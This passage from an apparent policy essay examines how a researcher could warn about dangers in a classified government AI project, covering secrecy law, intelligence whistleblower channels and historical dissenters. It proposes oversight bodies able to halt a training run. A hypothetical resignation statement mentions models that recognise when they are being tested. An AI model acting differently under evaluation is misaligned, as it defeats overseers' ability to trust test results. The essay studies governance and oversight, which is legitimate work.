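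She might not be free to publish unclassified opinions immediately either. People with access to the most sensitive intelligence usually agree to submit their writing for prepublication review, including anything they write after they leave. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made a former CIA officer give up the profits from a book he had published without review, even though the government conceded for the purposes of the case that it contained no classified information.

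Congress could impose stricter secrecy by copying the rules for nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about weapon design and the production of nuclear material is "restricted data" from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out alone. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to block a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after others published similar information. Higher courts therefore never decided whether the government can constitutionally use the rule to silence someone who has had no access to its secrets.

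If Congress applied this approach to AI, it could make training methods secret at every company without taking over any of them. A researcher with no clearance could then commit a crime by explaining why her employer's training run was dangerous. A narrower law that covered only model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would protect them from theft but still let her describe how the model behaved.

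### Where a cleared insider can report

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets employees and contractors of intelligence agencies bring an "urgent concern" to Congress through an inspector general, an official who investigates wrongdoing within an agency. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible and then sends it to the agency's head, who has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general doesn't find it credible, the insider can still contact the committees, but has to give notice first and follow instructions on handling secrets.

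An urgent concern includes a serious problem in running an intelligence activity, but not a difference of opinion about public policy. An agency would probably describe a general warning that AI is too dangerous to build as a difference of opinion.

The 1998 act didn't forbid retaliation. A presidential directive in 2012 and a law in 2014 protected intelligence employees from it, and Congress extended the protection to contractors in 2018. Like the AI whistleblower bill, these rules protect people who report a "substantial and specific danger" even if no law is broken. They also forbid agencies to revoke a clearance as punishment. But an insider who loses a clearance mostly has to appeal within the executive branch, because courts rarely second-guess such decisions.

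The protections would also depend on which agency ran the project. US law lets employees of ordinary defence contractors eventually take a retaliation claim to federal court, but this provision excludes the intelligence agencies. An engineer could therefore have weaker protection if the NSA ran the project than if another part of the Pentagon did.

In 2019, an intelligence officer complained through this system that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The inspector general found the complaint credible, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress on the Justice Department's advice. The committees received it about six weeks after the officer filed it, and only after the inspector general had told them it existed.

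### Dissent in earlier secret programmes

The physicist Leo Szilard warned the US government twice about nuclear weapons. In 1939 he drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein told President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible. Aschenbrenner recounts that officials responded slowly and began a full-scale effort only in December 1941. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had refused publicly stated surrender terms. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, held the petition until 1 August, five days before the United States bombed Hiroshima, and Truman probably never saw it.

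Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb, and resigned in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up its effort. Security officers suspected him of spying, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues his real reasons for leaving. His resignation therefore had no effect on the project, and colleagues with the same doubts couldn't learn that he shared them.

Daniel Ellsberg broke the law to give the public a classified history of American policy in Vietnam that he had helped write. He first took it to senators, who wouldn't release it. The *New York Times* began to publish it in June 1971. The history showed that successive governments had misled the public, and it deepened distrust of officials, though most Americans already considered the war a mistake. Ellsberg faced up to 115 years in prison until a judge dismissed the charges in 1973 because of government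 misconduct, including a burglary at his psychiatrist's office.

Edward Snowden's disclosures had a clearer legal result. In June 2013 Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Two years later Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended that programme and would almost certainly not have passed then without the disclosures. Prosecutors had charged Snowden under the Espionage Act within weeks of the first reports, and he went to Russia.

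The intelligence committees already knew about the NSA's collection of phone records. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence at a public hearing whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans, and the director answered "No, sir." Wyden knew this was false but couldn't lawfully explain why. A legislator who learns of a danger in a secret AI project could also be legally barred from explaining it to the public.

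### The same resignation, with a clearance

Suppose a researcher on a classified AI project run by an intelligence agency wants to resign with the statement Jacob Coxon published in September 2026. She first has to submit it for review. The reviewers are supposed to remove only classified information, so they might leave in her opinion that the project is gambling with people's lives, but they would probably cut her remark that the models recognise tests. If the project's existence is classified, they could stop her from mentioning it at all.

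Secrecy therefore removes the parts of a warning that outsiders could check and leaves the expressed concern, which sceptics already discount. It also makes corroboration harder. Evan Hubinger publicly supported Coxon the next day, but in a secret project her colleagues would also need to go through review.

She can be more specific in private. The table traces what she may disclose and who could act on it.

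| Recipient | May she share classified details? | Power over the training run |
|---|---|---|
| Her managers | Yes, if cleared for the project | Can pause it or pass the warning upwards |
| Inspector general | Yes | Can investigate, but can't order a halt |
| Intelligence committees | Yes, through the official procedure | Can question officials and try to cut funding |
| President | In practice, only through others | Can stop it immediately |
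| Outside evaluator without a clearance | No | None |
| Press and public | No | Can put pressure on officials, if they find out |

The procedure also takes time. In the earlier example of a 90-day training run, an engineer went to an agency on day 59. If she went to an inspector general instead, and everyone used the full time allowed, the complaint would reach the committees on day 80, with ten days of training left. The committees would still have to persuade the president or the rest of Congress to act.

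### When the overseer is also the builder

The president is the only person in the table who could certainly stop the run, but would also be responsible for starting it. Kokotajlo argues that a president who knows nothing about a project might shut it down after hearing from a whistleblower, while one who has already approved it would be more likely to think "Traitor!" and could help discredit the source. He also expects the White House to consult few outside experts, since each one is another possible leak.

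General Groves's handling of the Szilard petition shows how easily the people running a project can delay a warning about it. The Atomic Energy Commission had a milder form of this conflict of interest because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Inspectors general are meant to be independent, but the president can remove them. Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025, including the Pentagon's.

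Supporters of state control can reply that a government could stop its own project much faster than it could stop a private company. It wouldn't need a new statute, and no company would sue to keep training. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme this way in November 1969. Matthew Meselson, a biologist who had seen the programme while consulting for the government, had argued against the weapons to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. But the military thought the weapons had limited value, whereas it might consider advanced AI indispensable.

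Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, agree that a national project might simplify a halt because fewer developers would have to coordinate. They still consider one too dangerous because it would rush to build advanced AI and could provoke China into racing harder. Forethought thinks a single project could give the US a bigger lead and so more time to pause. But pausing could be politically harder if the government had created the project to beat China.

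The invented probabilities used earlier can show how often officials would have to act for the reply to hold. At a private company, a warning that is believed has a 40% chance of reaching officials with a power they can use, and those officials have a 30% chance of acting in time. Suppose state control raises the chance of reaching such officials to 90%. Insiders' warnings would then lead to a halt more often than at a private company if officials acted more than about 13% of the time. If fear of prosecution also halved the share of insiders who spoke up, officials would have to act more than about 27% of the time, which is close to the 30% assumed for a private company.

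The government could improve those odds by giving someone outside the project the authority to stop it. Aschenbrenner suggests the Senate should confirm the project's key officials, which would give legislators some influence but leave the same people in charge of both building the AI and deciding whether to stop. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* recommends a board that limits how much AI may speed up the project's own research, with stricter oversight as the models improve.

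Congress could also create a committee like the old Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had a legal right to be kept "fully and currently informed". The new committee would need cleared technical staff who could question engineers without going through the project's managers. Forethought doubts that formal checks would hold once a project became very powerful. Congress would therefore have to set up these checks before the secrecy began, because afterwards an insider who saw them failing couldn't lawfully tell the public.
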